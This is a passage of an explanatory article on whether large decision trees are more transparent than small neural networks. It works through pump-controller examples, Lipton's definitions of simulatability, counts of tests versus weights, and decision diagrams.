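# Whether a large decision tree is more transparent than a small neural network

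## What does it mean to call a decision tree or a neural network transparent?

In machine learning, a model is transparent to the extent that a person can understand how it works by examining the model itself. Decision trees have long had a reputation for transparency. A decision tree produces an answer through a chain of yes/no tests on its inputs, and a person who can read the tests can follow the chain. People commonly call neural networks black boxes. A neural network produces an answer by multiplying and adding numbers, sometimes billions of them.

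Decision trees have a reputation for being transparent and neural networks for being opaque because a typical tree is small enough to print and a typical network is far too large for that. But a learning program can also produce a tree with a million endpoints, which nobody will read in full, or a network with a few hundred weights, which fits on a page. Researchers use the word "understand" in several ways, which lead to different answers about which of these two a person would understand better.

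The question matters in practice for controllers. A controller is a model that repeatedly maps the current state of a system to an action. For example, it takes in sensor readings and sets a pump speed or a switch position, the system changes, and it takes in new readings. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, error and reward, a controller is usually called a "policy". The people responsible for pumps, cooling plant or power lines want to know what a controller will do before it does it.

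### The same pump as a tree and as a network

Suppose a pump fills a water tank from which customers draw. Two measurements describe the state: the level L of the tank in metres, and the demand D in litres per second. The controller sets the speed of the pump as a percentage of its maximum. An invented tree for this job has three tests:

1. Is the level below 2 m? If yes, go to test 2. If no, go to test 3.
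2. Is demand above 30 litres per second? If yes, run at 100 percent. If no, run at 60 percent.
3. Is the level below 4 m? If yes, run at 30 percent. If no, switch off.

Test 1 is the root of the tree, and the four speeds are its leaves. A branch is the sequence of tests from the root to one leaf, and the depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest branch, which is two here. With 1 m of water in the tank and a demand of 40 litres per second, the answers to tests 1 and 2 are both yes, so the pump runs at 100 percent and test 3 is not used.

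A neural network does the same job with arithmetic. It consists of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. The commonest such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a pump controller with two hidden ReLU units, "hidden" meaning that they sit between the inputs and the output:

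- a = max(0, 2 − L + 0.05 × D)
- b = max(0, −0.5 − L + 0.05 × D)
- speed = 40 × a − 40 × b

For the same state, with L = 1 and D = 40, unit a is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 and unit b is −0.5 − 1 + 2 = 0.5. The speed is again 120 − 20 = 100 percent. But with 3 m in the tank and a demand of 30 litres per second, the tree gives 30 percent and the network 20, because the tree has only four possible speeds while the network's output varies continuously between 0 and 100.

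Eight numbers define this network, three in each hidden unit and two at the output, and every decision uses all eight. Each decision by the tree uses two of its three tests. The difference hardly matters in a case this small, but it grows with the tree.

### Why engineers turn networks into trees

Networks that learn to run real equipment are much larger than this one, and their owners may have to answer for what they do. Ringer (2026) writes in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that a neural network is typically not an option in settings that demand verification and accountability. The common remedy is distillation, which means training a simpler model, such as a tree, to imitate a trained network. An engineer runs the network through many states, records the action it outputs in each, and fits a tree to the recorded pairs. Starting with a network is useful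 because small changes to its weights change its output gradually, which suits the standard training methods, whereas a test in a tree either flips or stays the same.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a decision tree distilled from a neural network that switches connections inside substations. The tree has a depth of 18 and 199 nodes (99 tests and 100 leaves). It picked the network's first choice of action in 78.3 percent of test states, and agreement rose to 99.9 percent when the comparison allowed the top three actions.

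The 78.3 percent figure means that the tree is a different controller from the network. If the operator replaces the network with the tree, someone who reads the tree's tests is reading the actual mechanism that runs the grid. If the network stays in charge and the tree is used only to explain it, the tree's first choice will differ from the network's in about one state out of five. Researchers call the second use a post hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's answers that need not reproduce the way the model reaches them.

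Distillation also does not guarantee something a person can read. Ringer separately requires a policy to be compact enough to read and simulate, and does not treat an explicit form as sufficient. For example, the grid researchers distilled the same network into a random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, in this case 100 trees with 190,628 nodes. Each node is as explicit as the tests in the pump tree, but the researchers still regard the forest as understandable mainly through tools that summarise it in aggregate.

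### Lipton's three notions of transparency

The vocabulary for this discussion comes largely from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and distinguished three things they might have in mind. Simulatability is a property of the model as a whole, decomposability concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, but no such guarantee was available for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency matters little here because an operator deals with a finished controller.

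A model is simulatable in the strict sense if a person can hold the whole model in mind at once. Under Lipton's more concrete working version, a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Both pump controllers easily meet this standard.

Lipton then noticed that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the distance from root to leaf, so a person may find any single decision quick to trace but the whole model impossible to take in. Simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the work of a single decision and the other on the size of the whole model. In an ordinary network, the work and the size grow together because each decision uses all the weights. Researchers still measure the two subtypes separately. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026),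 for instance, reports both the average number of checks per decision and the number and total length of the rules.

Lipton granted that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argued that human capacity is so limited that disagreement about it can span only several orders of magnitude. A minute and a week differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and models differ in size by much more than that. Lipton concluded from this that no family of models, including trees, is interpretable by nature. High-dimensional linear models, unwieldy lists of rules and deep decision trees "could all be considered less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks". This sentence is unchanged in the 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

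Lipton's claim is modest. He wrote "could", compared only deep trees with compact networks, and gave no sizes at which a network becomes more transparent than a tree. He supported the claim with an argument about human limits rather than an experiment, though later work, such as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), has tried to test simulatability by measuring running time and memory. The argument is stronger for understanding a whole model than for following a single decision, where a branch of twenty tests may still be less work than a few hundred multiplications.

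Lipton also set reinforcement learning aside and wrote mainly about models that make one prediction at a time. The definitions apply to a controller's individual decisions, but they do not cover what happens when each action changes the next state. An operator could understand every decision a pump controller makes and still misjudge what will happen in the tank over an hour.

Decomposability instead requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Trees do well by this standard. Lipton's example of a node is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and the tests in the pump tree are just as plain. The distilled grid tree first tests which busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) element 8 connects to, and an engineer who knows what element 8 is can picture that immediately.

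The pump network also has a simple interpretation. The expression 2 + 0.05 × D can be read as a target level of 2 m plus another metre for every 20 litres per second of demand. Unit a is then the shortfall, the distance from the water up to the target. The pump runs at 40 percent for each metre of shortfall, and unit b subtracts any excess over 100 percent. This description covers every state the tank can be in. It was easy to find because the weights are round numbers and both units weigh the inputs in the same proportions. Training does not guarantee either property, and in a trained network with fifty hidden units, a given weighted sum of water level and demand may not correspond to anything an engineer has a name for.

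Lipton gave two warnings about decomposability that also apply to trees. First, the inputs must be meaningful, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. A test such as "is feature 17 below 0.42?" is easy to carry out but explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what feature 17 measures. Second, a part that looks meaningful can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who saw only a positive weight could conclude that vaccination causes flu.

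### Do the three notions form a ladder?

Lipton listed the notions without ranking them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), arranges them in a hierarchy: every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. In this hierarchy, a tree becomes less transparent as it grows. A person can simulate a small tree with familiar features. A tree with more nodes is decomposable but no longer simulatable, because each part still makes sense but nobody can evaluate the whole. An even larger tree with complex relations between features is only algorithmically transparent.

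This is a useful account of trees, and it agrees with Lipton that a tree can lose its transparency as it grows. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a single perceptron, a network of one unit, as simulatable, but they class multi-layer networks as failing on all three levels, whatever their size. The pump network's output takes three lines to work out, but because the network has a hidden layer, they treat it as opaque, along with networks of a billion weights. Tree ensembles such as the grid researchers' forest also fail on all three levels.

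The nesting does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the network in the pump example had awkward trained weights instead of round ones, a person with a pencil could still step through it in a minute, so it would remain simulatable in Lipton's working sense. But its units might no longer mean anything, and it might not be possible to prove anything about how training arrived at them. A three-test tree on anonymous features is also simulatable without being decomposable.

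Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can reply that simulation, as they define it, requires a person to reason about the entire model at once as well as carry out its steps. Reasoning about the whole is hard when the parts mean nothing. They also redefine algorithmic transparency to include the user's grasp of how the model gets from input to output, along with the mathematics of training. These readings make the ladder more coherent, but they don't justify the blanket verdict on multi-layer networks, because a person can reason about the whole pump network in terms of target and shortfall. The survey's own definition of explainability offers a better criterion because it makes explanation relative to an audience. A control engineer may understand a ramp with a ceiling at a glance, while a shift operator would prefer the four leaves.

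### A dispute partly about the definition

Much depends on which definition of transparency is used. *One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, divides Lipton's simulatability into two kinds. A model has "decision simulatability" if a person could step through its procedure and get the same output for any input. It has "theory simulatability" if a person could study it for a few hours and then, without the study material, run it using a pen and blank paper. The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that explores many possible continuations and keeps statistics on how they turn out. Someone can learn the method in an hour and then apply it, though slowly. The same person could study an image classifier's weights for hours and learn nothing they could apply.

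A commenter objected that a large decision tree fails this test for the same reason, since nobody would remember all the yes/no questions and how they connect. The commenter accepted the definition, but argued that anyone who adopts it can't go on believing that decision trees are interpretable, because "large decision trees and neural nets are both uninterpretable". The post's author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones, and had already made an exception for very small networks, whose weights a person could memorise.

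Together, those two concessions reverse the usual ranking for these models. The pump network passes the blank-paper test, while a tree with a million leaves fails it. Both pass the test of stepping through one decision with the model in front of you, and the tree may well be quicker. People may therefore agree on every fact about the big tree and still disagree about whether it is transparent.

Another participant proposed that the real distinction is compressibility, meaning how short a description can be and still reproduce the model. The pump network is compressible because it can be described in one sentence about shortfall. A huge tree can also be compressible if its million leaves repeat a pattern that someone can state briefly. However, participants noted in the discussion that a short description may exist but be too hard to find in the time available.

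### One decision or the whole model

The University of York's *Interpretability techniques*, a page of safety guidance, distinguishes interpreting a single decision from interpreting a model's whole logic. Local inspection means examining why a model gives its answer for one input or along one branch. Global comprehension means knowing how the model behaves over all its inputs. A person can inspect a model locally without comprehending it globally, and this is usually the case with a large tree.

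Operators want understanding for four purposes, which need different mixes of local inspection and global comprehension. The simplest is following one decision. If an operator sees the pump running at full speed in the middle of the night, the two tests on the tree's branch, or the network's three lines of arithmetic, explain why. Understanding the whole controller is the opposite extreme. A plant manager about to hand the tank over to the controller needs to know all four leaves of the tree, or the network's rule about target and shortfall.

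Predicting a change falls in between. Suppose the tank stands at 1 m and demand drops from 31 to 29 litres per second. The tree cuts the pump from 100 percent to 60, and the network lowers it from 100 to 98. Someone who had read only the branch that applies at 31 would know that the tree's answer might change below 30, but would have to read another branch to learn the new setting.

After an incident, the engineer knows the bad state and can trace the decision that went with it. Before any incident, the engineer has to ask whether a bad state exists at all, for example one in which the tank is nearly empty and the pump is off. In the tree, both leaves for a level below 2 m run the pump at 60 percent or more. In the network, the target is never lower than 2 m, so with less than 1 m of water the shortfall exceeds 1 m and the pump speed exceeds 40 percent. Neither controller has that fault,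 but proving this required the whole model or a general rule about it.

Using a distilled tree as a stand-in for a network makes faults harder to find. The LessWrong post discusses a method that trains networks to be easy for a small tree to imitate. The tree and the network agreed on about 85 to 90 percent of test examples. One commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the other 10 to 15 percent of cases, and the post's author had no good answer ready.

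## How much must a person read to follow one decision, and to read the whole model?

Lipton observed that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of its branches. We can measure this difference by simple counting, and use the same method to compare the tree with a small network.

### Counting tests and weights

A tree with a single leaf has no tests, and each new test replaces one leaf with two. A tree with L leaves therefore has L − 1 tests, whatever its shape. The pump tree, for example, has four leaves and three tests.

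Branch length depends on the tree's shape. A tree with at most d tests on any branch can have up to 2^d leaves, so three tests per branch are enough for eight leaves. The longest branch of a tree with L leaves must therefore contain at least log2 L tests, where log2 L is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach L. A balanced tree, whose branches are as equal in length as possible, achieves this minimum, rounded up to a whole number. Doubling the number of leaves in a balanced tree roughly doubles the total number of tests but adds only one to each branch.

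In a dense neural network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Every decision uses all the weights, so a person must read the whole network to follow one decision. A layer with n inputs and m units has n × m weights and m biases, which are constants that the units add to their sums.

Suppose a pumping station has eight sensor readings, and its controller chooses among four pump settings. One candidate is a balanced tree with 1,000,000 leaves. Since 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576, no decision takes more than 20 comparisons, but the tree has 999,999 tests in all. The other candidate is a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and one output for each setting, where the highest output wins. It has these weights:

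- from the readings to the first hidden layer, 8 × 16 = 128
- from the first hidden layer to the second, 16 × 16 = 256
- from the second hidden layer to the outputs, 16 × 4 = 64

That makes 448 weights, so one decision takes 448 multiplications and as many additions. The 36 biases bring the total to 484 parameters.

| Model | One decision | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, 1,000,000 leaves | up to 20 comparisons | 999,999 tests |
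| Balanced tree, 162 leaves | up to 8 comparisons | 161 tests |
| Network, 8 inputs, 16 + 16 hidden units, 4 outputs | 448 multiplications | 484 parameters |

At 50 tests to a page, the million-leaf tree would fill 20,000 pages, while the network fits on one. But following a single decision by the tree requires reading only about 20 of its million tests, or 0.002 percent.

The table includes the 162-leaf tree because it contains exactly as many numbers as the network, 484. Each of its 161 tests has two numbers, one to identify the reading and one for the threshold, and each leaf has one number for the pump setting. Even at equal size, a decision takes 8 steps in the tree and 448 in the network, because the tree's structure lets a reader ignore nearly everything else. Reading the whole tree takes longer as it grows, and its disadvantage against this particular network begins at about 162 leaves.

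A reader of the network can also skip a little of the work. When a ReLU unit outputs zero, its outgoing weights have no effect on that decision. If half the hidden units in each layer output zero, the reader does 288 multiplications instead of 448. The 128 multiplications in the first layer remain, because the reader has to do them to find out which units in that layer output zero.

The work of following one decision also grows faster with size in the network than in the tree. Widening both hidden layers from 16 units to 32 about triples the multiplications, to 1,408, while doubling the number of leaves in the million-leaf tree raises the comparisons from 20 to 21.

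### Reading part of a tree

Operators often want to understand more than one decision but less than the whole model, such as what the controller does at night or whenever one tank is out of service. A tree can greatly reduce how much they must read. If ten tests at the top of the balanced million-leaf tree establish that the station is in the situation of interest, they need to read only the subtree below those tests, which has about 1,000 leaves.

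A reader can study one situation by reading a single part of the tree only if the tree separates the situations near its root. If every branch tests for low demand last, a reader interested only in low demand still has 500,000 leaves to read, half the total, scattered over the whole tree. Training algorithms choose tests by how well they separate the recorded examples, and these tests may not match the way operators divide up their work.

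In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) let people split the inputs into regions in advance, then train a network so that a small tree can imitate it well in each region. Their example is a hospital where doctors don't expect the same treatment rules to hold for surgical patients and everyone else. A similar split for a pumping station might separate normal running, maintenance and drought. The trees would still only imitate the network, but each reader could start with the tree that matters to them.

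### Lopsided trees

The figure of 20 comparisons holds only for a balanced tree. In a chain, the least balanced kind of tree, each test either gives an answer or passes the state on to the next test. The longest branch of a chain with 1,000,000 leaves has 999,999 tests. A chain with only 450 leaves has a branch of 449 tests, one more than the network's 448 multiplications.

Trained trees usually fall somewhere in between. The distilled power-grid tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, while a balanced tree with 100 leaves would have a depth of 7. A path of 18 tests is still short to read, but it is about two and a half times as long as the longest path in the balanced tree.

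Long branches matter less if the controller rarely uses them. Suppose each test in the million-leaf chain settles half of the states that reach it. Half of all decisions then take one test, a quarter take two, an eighth take three, and the average is two. If decisions reached every leaf equally often, the average would be about 500,000. The work needed to follow a decision therefore depends on which states occur as well as on the tree's shape.

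### Average branch length as a measure

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, built a measure of complexity on this point. Their average path length is the average number of tests between the root and the leaf over a chosen set of example inputs. With N examples, it is

average branch length = (1/N) × (tests for example 1 + tests for example 2 + … + tests for example N).

They wanted a measure of simulatability in Lipton's sense, and this average directly counts the steps a person would take. They also considered the total number of nodes, but objected that it could penalise an accurate tree that has short branches for most inputs and needs longer logic only for a few outliers.

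Wu and colleagues used the measure to train networks. At each stage they fitted a tree to the network's current answers and penalised the network if the tree's average branch length was high. Fitting a tree does not give the smooth signal that network training needs, so a second, smaller network learned to estimate the branch length from the first network's weights. In one demonstration, a network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units had to learn a curved boundary between two groups of points. The penalty produced accurate networks with simple, tree-like boundaries, which the usual penalties on large weights did not. However, a network that does well on this measure still has all its weights, more than 11,000 in this case. The measure describes how simply a tree can imitate the network, and improving it does not make the network itself any easier to follow.

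*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) studies a training method based on much the same choice. The learning program receives a separate reward for each test it performs before acting, and setting this reward low pushes the program towards short branches. The method has no separate penalty for the number of leaves.

For an infrastructure controller, the average number of tests per decision over ordinary operation can be low even when emergency decisions take many tests to follow. Suppose 99 percent of states take 3 tests and the remaining 1 percent take 200. The average is just under 5, but if that 1 percent consists of burst mains and power failures, an engineer investigating an incident will have to read a 200-test branch. The length of the longest branch, or a separate average over emergencies, would be more informative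 for that engineer.

The measure also depends on what counts as a test. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* applies it to Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. An earlier system called NUDGE, which chooses each joystick action by logical rules, had 16 rules with 46 conditions and needed 23.56 tests per decision on average. The new system has between two and four rules and needs 2.5 or 3 tests. But its rules choose only among broad skills such as "surface" or "fight enemies", and a neural network carries out the chosen skill. The researchers state that their count excludes those networks, so a reader can learn from the tests why the submarine is surfacing but not how it steers.

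With a set of rules, looking only at the parts needed for one decision may save little reading. NUDGE makes 23.56 checks per decision, equal to about half its 46 conditions, whereas the balanced million-leaf tree uses one test in 50,000.

Researchers sometimes compare the part of a tree used for one decision with the whole of a rival model. *ConceptTree* (2026), which describes a system that selects skills for a robot arm, counts the concepts on the branches that the tree used in testing and compares them with all the nonzero weights of a linear classifier. This is fair for following one decision, since the linear classifier uses all those weights every time. The researchers therefore claim that the tree has an advantage in step-by-step diagnosis, where someone has to trace a failure to the condition that caused it. The comparison doesn't show which model is shorter as a whole.

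### Forty thousand controllers as plain programs

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* measures how much work a decision takes and how large the model is, for trees and networks. User studies suggest that some types of controller are easier to interpret than others, but such studies are expensive, so the researchers looked for measurements that a computer could make instead.

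They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. The small networks had two hidden layers, with between 2 and 16 units per layer. One task was LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with eight readings and four actions, so the largest network for it has the same shape as the pumping-station network above.

The researchers then "unfolded" every controller, rewriting it as plain Python without a machine-learning library. A single library command can multiply a whole table of weights by a list of inputs. Unfolding spells out each multiplication and addition, as in the line a = max(0, 2 − L + 0.05 × D) from the pump network. A tree becomes nested if/else statements. The programs follow PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python, so that differences in layout do not distort the comparison.

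Unfolding was necessary because run times also depend on software, as earlier measurements show. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that trees with 64 tests took an average of 79 microseconds per decision as Python programs and 236 microseconds in scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library. Networks averaged 466 microseconds in PyTorch, another library. A person would face the same tests in either version of a tree, so the threefold difference reflects software overhead. Some of the gap between trees and networks presumably does too.

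With everything in one language, the researchers used running time to represent the work of a single decision and file size to represent the work of reading the whole model. (They also timed software that verifies controllers, which is a different question.)

Trees ran faster than networks, as expected from the number of operations each needs. A balanced tree with 128 leaves needs 7 comparisons, while even the smallest network for LunarLander, with two layers of 2 units, needs 28 multiplications.

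Networks could have smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters. Part of the reason may be that Python indents a tree's nested lines. A balanced tree with 127 tests and 128 leaves contains 382 numbers. With short variable names and thresholds to four decimal places, the program is about 14,600 characters long, of which about 10,200 are indentation. Without the indentation, it would be only about 4,300. The 484-parameter network, written in the same way, takes roughly 7,000. A person doesn't read spaces, so a modestly smaller file for the network may mean little at this scale.

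The researchers also compared each controller's simplicity with its reward (its score on the task). The best trade-off came from a network on LunarLander and from a tree on Pong, a table tennis video game. A buyer who wants the simplest adequate controller therefore needs to look at the task before choosing the type of model.

A large tree can evidently play LunarLander well. Ringer distilled a tree with up to 1,024 leaves for this game, and it scored 233 on average, compared with 149 for the network it imitated. Ringer suggests that the network had overfitted, meaning it had adapted too closely to its training. This is compatible with the benchmark result for LunarLander, because the benchmark was about how much a controller achieves for its size.

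### Does running time stand for human effort?

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and concluded that interpretability can't be compared consistently and objectively across different types of model. They used separate measures for each type, such as the size of a tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model, and compared the types only on performance.

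Unfolding partly addresses this objection by putting all the models into one notation, but a line of one program may still take more effort to read than a line of another. Comparing two numbers and multiplying them are both quick for a computer. But while people can see immediately that 3.1 is less than 4, most would use a calculator to multiply 0.37 by −1.42.

If a person needs five seconds for a comparison and twenty seconds to do a multiplication and its addition on a calculator, following one decision takes less than two minutes in the million-leaf tree and about two and a half hours in the network. The network takes about 22 times as many steps but about 90 times as much human time, so running time would rank the two models correctly but understate the tree's advantage.

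Wu and colleagues say that even simple networks with a few dozen units can have far too many parameters for a person to step through easily, which would rule out the pumping-station network, with its 36 units. Their judgement is plausible for an operator responding to an alarm, but less so for an accident investigator who has a week. Lipton's "reasonable time" could mean either.

People can also save effort in ways that running time does not measure. Someone checking the network by hand can round the weights and stop early once it is clear which output will be largest. Someone following a large tree has to find the next test among thousands of pages, although a computer could display the right branch.

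File size is a weaker proxy for transparency, because printing a model's weights to eight decimal places instead of four makes the file larger but the model no harder to understand. At five seconds per test or parameter, reading the million-leaf tree would take about 35 working weeks, and reading the network's 484 parameters would take 40 minutes. After those 40 minutes, the network's reader would have seen every parameter but might have no idea what the controller does. In the same time, the tree's reader would have covered 480 tests and could state exactly what happens in a few hundred narrow situations. Size limits how much of a model a person can take in, but it is otherwise a poor guide to how much they will understand.

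A controller also makes many decisions, so *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) treats time as a further dimension of interpretability. If the pumping station decides once a minute, following an hour of operation takes up to 1,200 comparisons with the tree and 26,880 multiplications with the network. The paper uses action chunking, in which the controller commits to several actions at once, to reduce the number of decisions. With one decision every five minutes, following the tree for an hour would take at most 240 comparisons. However, the station would run for longer on each set of readings, which may be acceptable for a large tank and dangerous for a pressure valve.

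### From 128 nodes to a million leaves

The benchmark's trees could have at most 256 leaves, because its settings capped the number of leaves at twice the number of nodes. The million-leaf tree has about 4,000 times that many.

Its finding on running time should nevertheless carry over to much larger trees if they stay roughly balanced. A balanced tree with 256 leaves needs 8 comparisons, and one with a million needs 20. On file size, larger trees compare worse with small networks. Networks with a few hundred parameters could already match trees of comparable size, so a tree thousands of times larger would have a much larger file than those networks, whether or not one counts the spaces.

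The results for small trees don't show how much more reward a controller earns when its tree grows from 256 leaves to a million. Ringer, whose study builds on the benchmark, tested trees of up to 1,024 leaves, but on simulated walking and running tasks even these scored well below the neural networks. The tree for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and the tree for Walker2d scored 1,815 against 3,917. Ringer thinks the limit on leaves probably explains the gap.

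Other tasks needed far fewer leaves than the limit allowed. The trees for MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when the limit was 2,048. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is easier still, but its tree kept growing as long as the settings permitted. Pruning later showed that six leaves were enough. The size of a distilled tree is therefore poor evidence of how complicated the task is.

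Later work has not yet tested how these measurements relate to human understanding. The benchmark appeared again at a 2025 workshop on programmatic reinforcement learning. Ringer's follow-up drops small networks from the comparison and uses the number of leaves as its measure, on the grounds that studies with human subjects have consistently favoured trees. For this claim, it cites only a position paper and Lipton's essay, which contains no experiment. Ringer acknowledges that the number of leaves is an untested substitute for human understanding, and that a larger tree with clear attributes might be easier to read than a smaller one.

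All these trees were also trained to imitate networks. Kohler and colleagues point out that the tree that best copies a network may differ substantially from the best tree for the task. They tried to avoid this problem by training trees directly on the task, in a toy world with four positions where a tree needs only one test. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, found the right tree in only 3 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for ordinary controllers in the same world. Kohler and colleagues recommend continuing with imitation or using trees whose layout is fixed before training. The size of a million-leaf tree made by imitation reflects how many leaves the training program used to copy a network, and a much smaller tree might do the job equally well.

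## When does the same rule need a huge tree but only a small network?

Comparing the sizes of a tree and a network is fairer when both give the same answer to every input. A distilled tree usually disagrees with the network it imitates in some states, so comparing their sizes does not show how much of the difference comes from the form of the model. For some rules, even the smallest tree that matches the network on every input is enormous, while the network can be written in one line.

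### Eleven sensors out of twenty-one

Suppose a pumping station has 21 pressure sensors, each reading high (1) or low (0), and the controller must shut the pumps down if at least 11 read high. A single perceptron, which is a unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can implement this rule. It gives each reading a weight of 1, adds them up, and triggers the shutdown if the sum is at least 11. Two ReLU units would also work, because max(0, s − 10) − max(0, s − 11) is 0 when the count s of high readings is 10 or less and 1 when it is 11 or more.

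A tree has to test the sensors one at a time. Every branch that ends in a trip must include at least 11 high readings. If a branch included only 10, the untested sensors might all be low, and the tree would trip when too few sensors were high.

There are C(21,11) = 352,716 inputs with exactly 11 high sensors, since C(21,11) is the number of ways to choose 11 things from 21. If one of these inputs reaches a tripping leaf, its 11 high sensors must be the ones tested as high on the branch to that leaf. No other input with exactly 11 high sensors has the same 11, so each of the 352,716 inputs needs its own leaf.

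The same argument works for the leaves that let the pumps run. The path to each one must include at least 11 low readings, and there are another 352,716 inputs with exactly 11 low sensors. The smallest tree therefore has at least 2 × 352,716 = 705,432 leaves. A tree that tests the sensors in order and stops after 11 highs or 11 lows has exactly this many. It would fill about 14,000 pages at 50 tests to a page.

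The tree for "at least 11 of 21" has short branches, with between 11 and 21 tests each. If a rule depends only on how many inputs are high, and its answer is not always the same, any tree for it has a branch that tests every input. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (Dahiya and Mahajan, 2022) cites this general result. Depth is therefore 21 for both "at least 1 of 21" and "at least 11 of 21", although the first rule needs only 22 leaves.

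### Repeated subtrees and decision diagrams

The tree is large because it repeats the same subtrees many times. After three tests that found one high and two lows, the remaining question is whether at least 10 of the other 18 sensors are high, regardless of which of the three was high. But a tree records earlier results only through the position of the current test, so the three possible orders lead to three identical subtrees. The repetition increases further down. The test "is sensor 21 high?" matters only when the first 20 sensors have split 10 to 10, which can happen in C(20,10) = 184,756 ways, so the tree has 184,756 copies of that test. Their leaves make up more than half of the tree's total.

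*Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* described this weakness in 1994. Once a test had separated groups of examples that behaved alike, tree-growing programs could not rejoin them, so they had to learn each copy of a subtree from a separate fragment of the data. Searching for nodes to merge during training took a lot of computation, because any subset of the current leaves was a candidate. In the sensor example, each copy of the last test covers two of the 2,097,152 possible combinations of readings, and the training data would rarely include both.

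A decision diagram is a tree in which identical subtrees are stored once, with several arrows leading to the shared copy. *A Decision Diagram Operation for Reachability* (2022) gives two rules for reducing a diagram whose tests come in a fixed order:

- Merge any parts that are identical.
- Remove any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place.

For a given order of tests, the result is unique, and *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026) adds that no diagram with that order is smaller.

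In the sensor example, the next step depends only on how many highs and lows have been read so far. Each count can be anything from 0 to 10 before the rule reaches an answer, so the diagram has 11 × 11 = 121 test nodes, plus one endpoint for "trip" and one for "run". No two test nodes can be merged, because they differ in the next sensor or in the number of highs still needed. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) illustrates the idea with "at least 2 of 3", for which the smallest tree has 5 tests and the diagram has 4.

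The saving depends on the threshold k. For "at least k of 21", the smallest tree has C(22,k) leaves, by the proof above, and the diagram has k × (22 − k) test nodes. The perceptron has 21 weights and a threshold for every k.

| Trip if at least | Leaves in the smallest tree | Test nodes in the diagram | Numbers in the perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 21 are high | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| 2 of 21 are high | 231 | 40 | 22 |
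| 5 of 21 are high | 26,334 | 85 | 22 |
| 11 of 21 are high | 705,432 | 121 | 22 |

The rule is hardly more complicated in the last row than in the first, so the tree grows through repetition. A reader could draw the 121 nodes as a square grid, with highs counted along one side and lows along the other, and soon realise that the controller is counting.

Following a decision through the diagram takes exactly the same tests as in the tree. The diagram also keeps much of the tree's convenience for software, since Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove their results about how hard explanations are to compute for a class of diagrams that includes trees. However, a node for "7 highs and 5 lows so far" no longer shows which sensors were high, so an investigator has to record the route.

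Anyone with a million-leaf tree should therefore try merging its identical subtrees before concluding that the controller is complicated. But merging works only on exact copies. In a trained tree, two subtrees may serve the same purpose but test the tank level against slightly different values, such as 2.01 m and 2.03 m, and the reduction rules would keep both. Merging also shrinks the tree less when the sensors have unequal weights, because the amount still needed then depends on which sensors are high, not only on how many.

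### A slanted boundary

A tree can also be large for reasons other than repetition. Let x be how empty the tank is and y the demand, each scaled from 0 to 1, and suppose a second pump should start when x + y is above 1. A perceptron needs only two weights and a threshold to represent this rule. On a chart of x against y, the rule's boundary is a diagonal line across a square.

Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, because each test compares one reading with one number. The tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Divide the square into k vertical strips, each 1/k wide. Within a strip the diagonal falls by 1/k, and the best single threshold for y is halfway down. The tree is then wrong in two small triangles, one on each side of the crossing point. Their short sides are 1/(2k) long, so each has an area of 1/(8k²), and the total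 error is

k strips × 2 triangles × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Limiting the error to 1 percent of the square takes 25 strips. Each strip has one leaf above its threshold and one below, which makes 50 leaves. Reducing the error to 0.1 percent takes 500 leaves.

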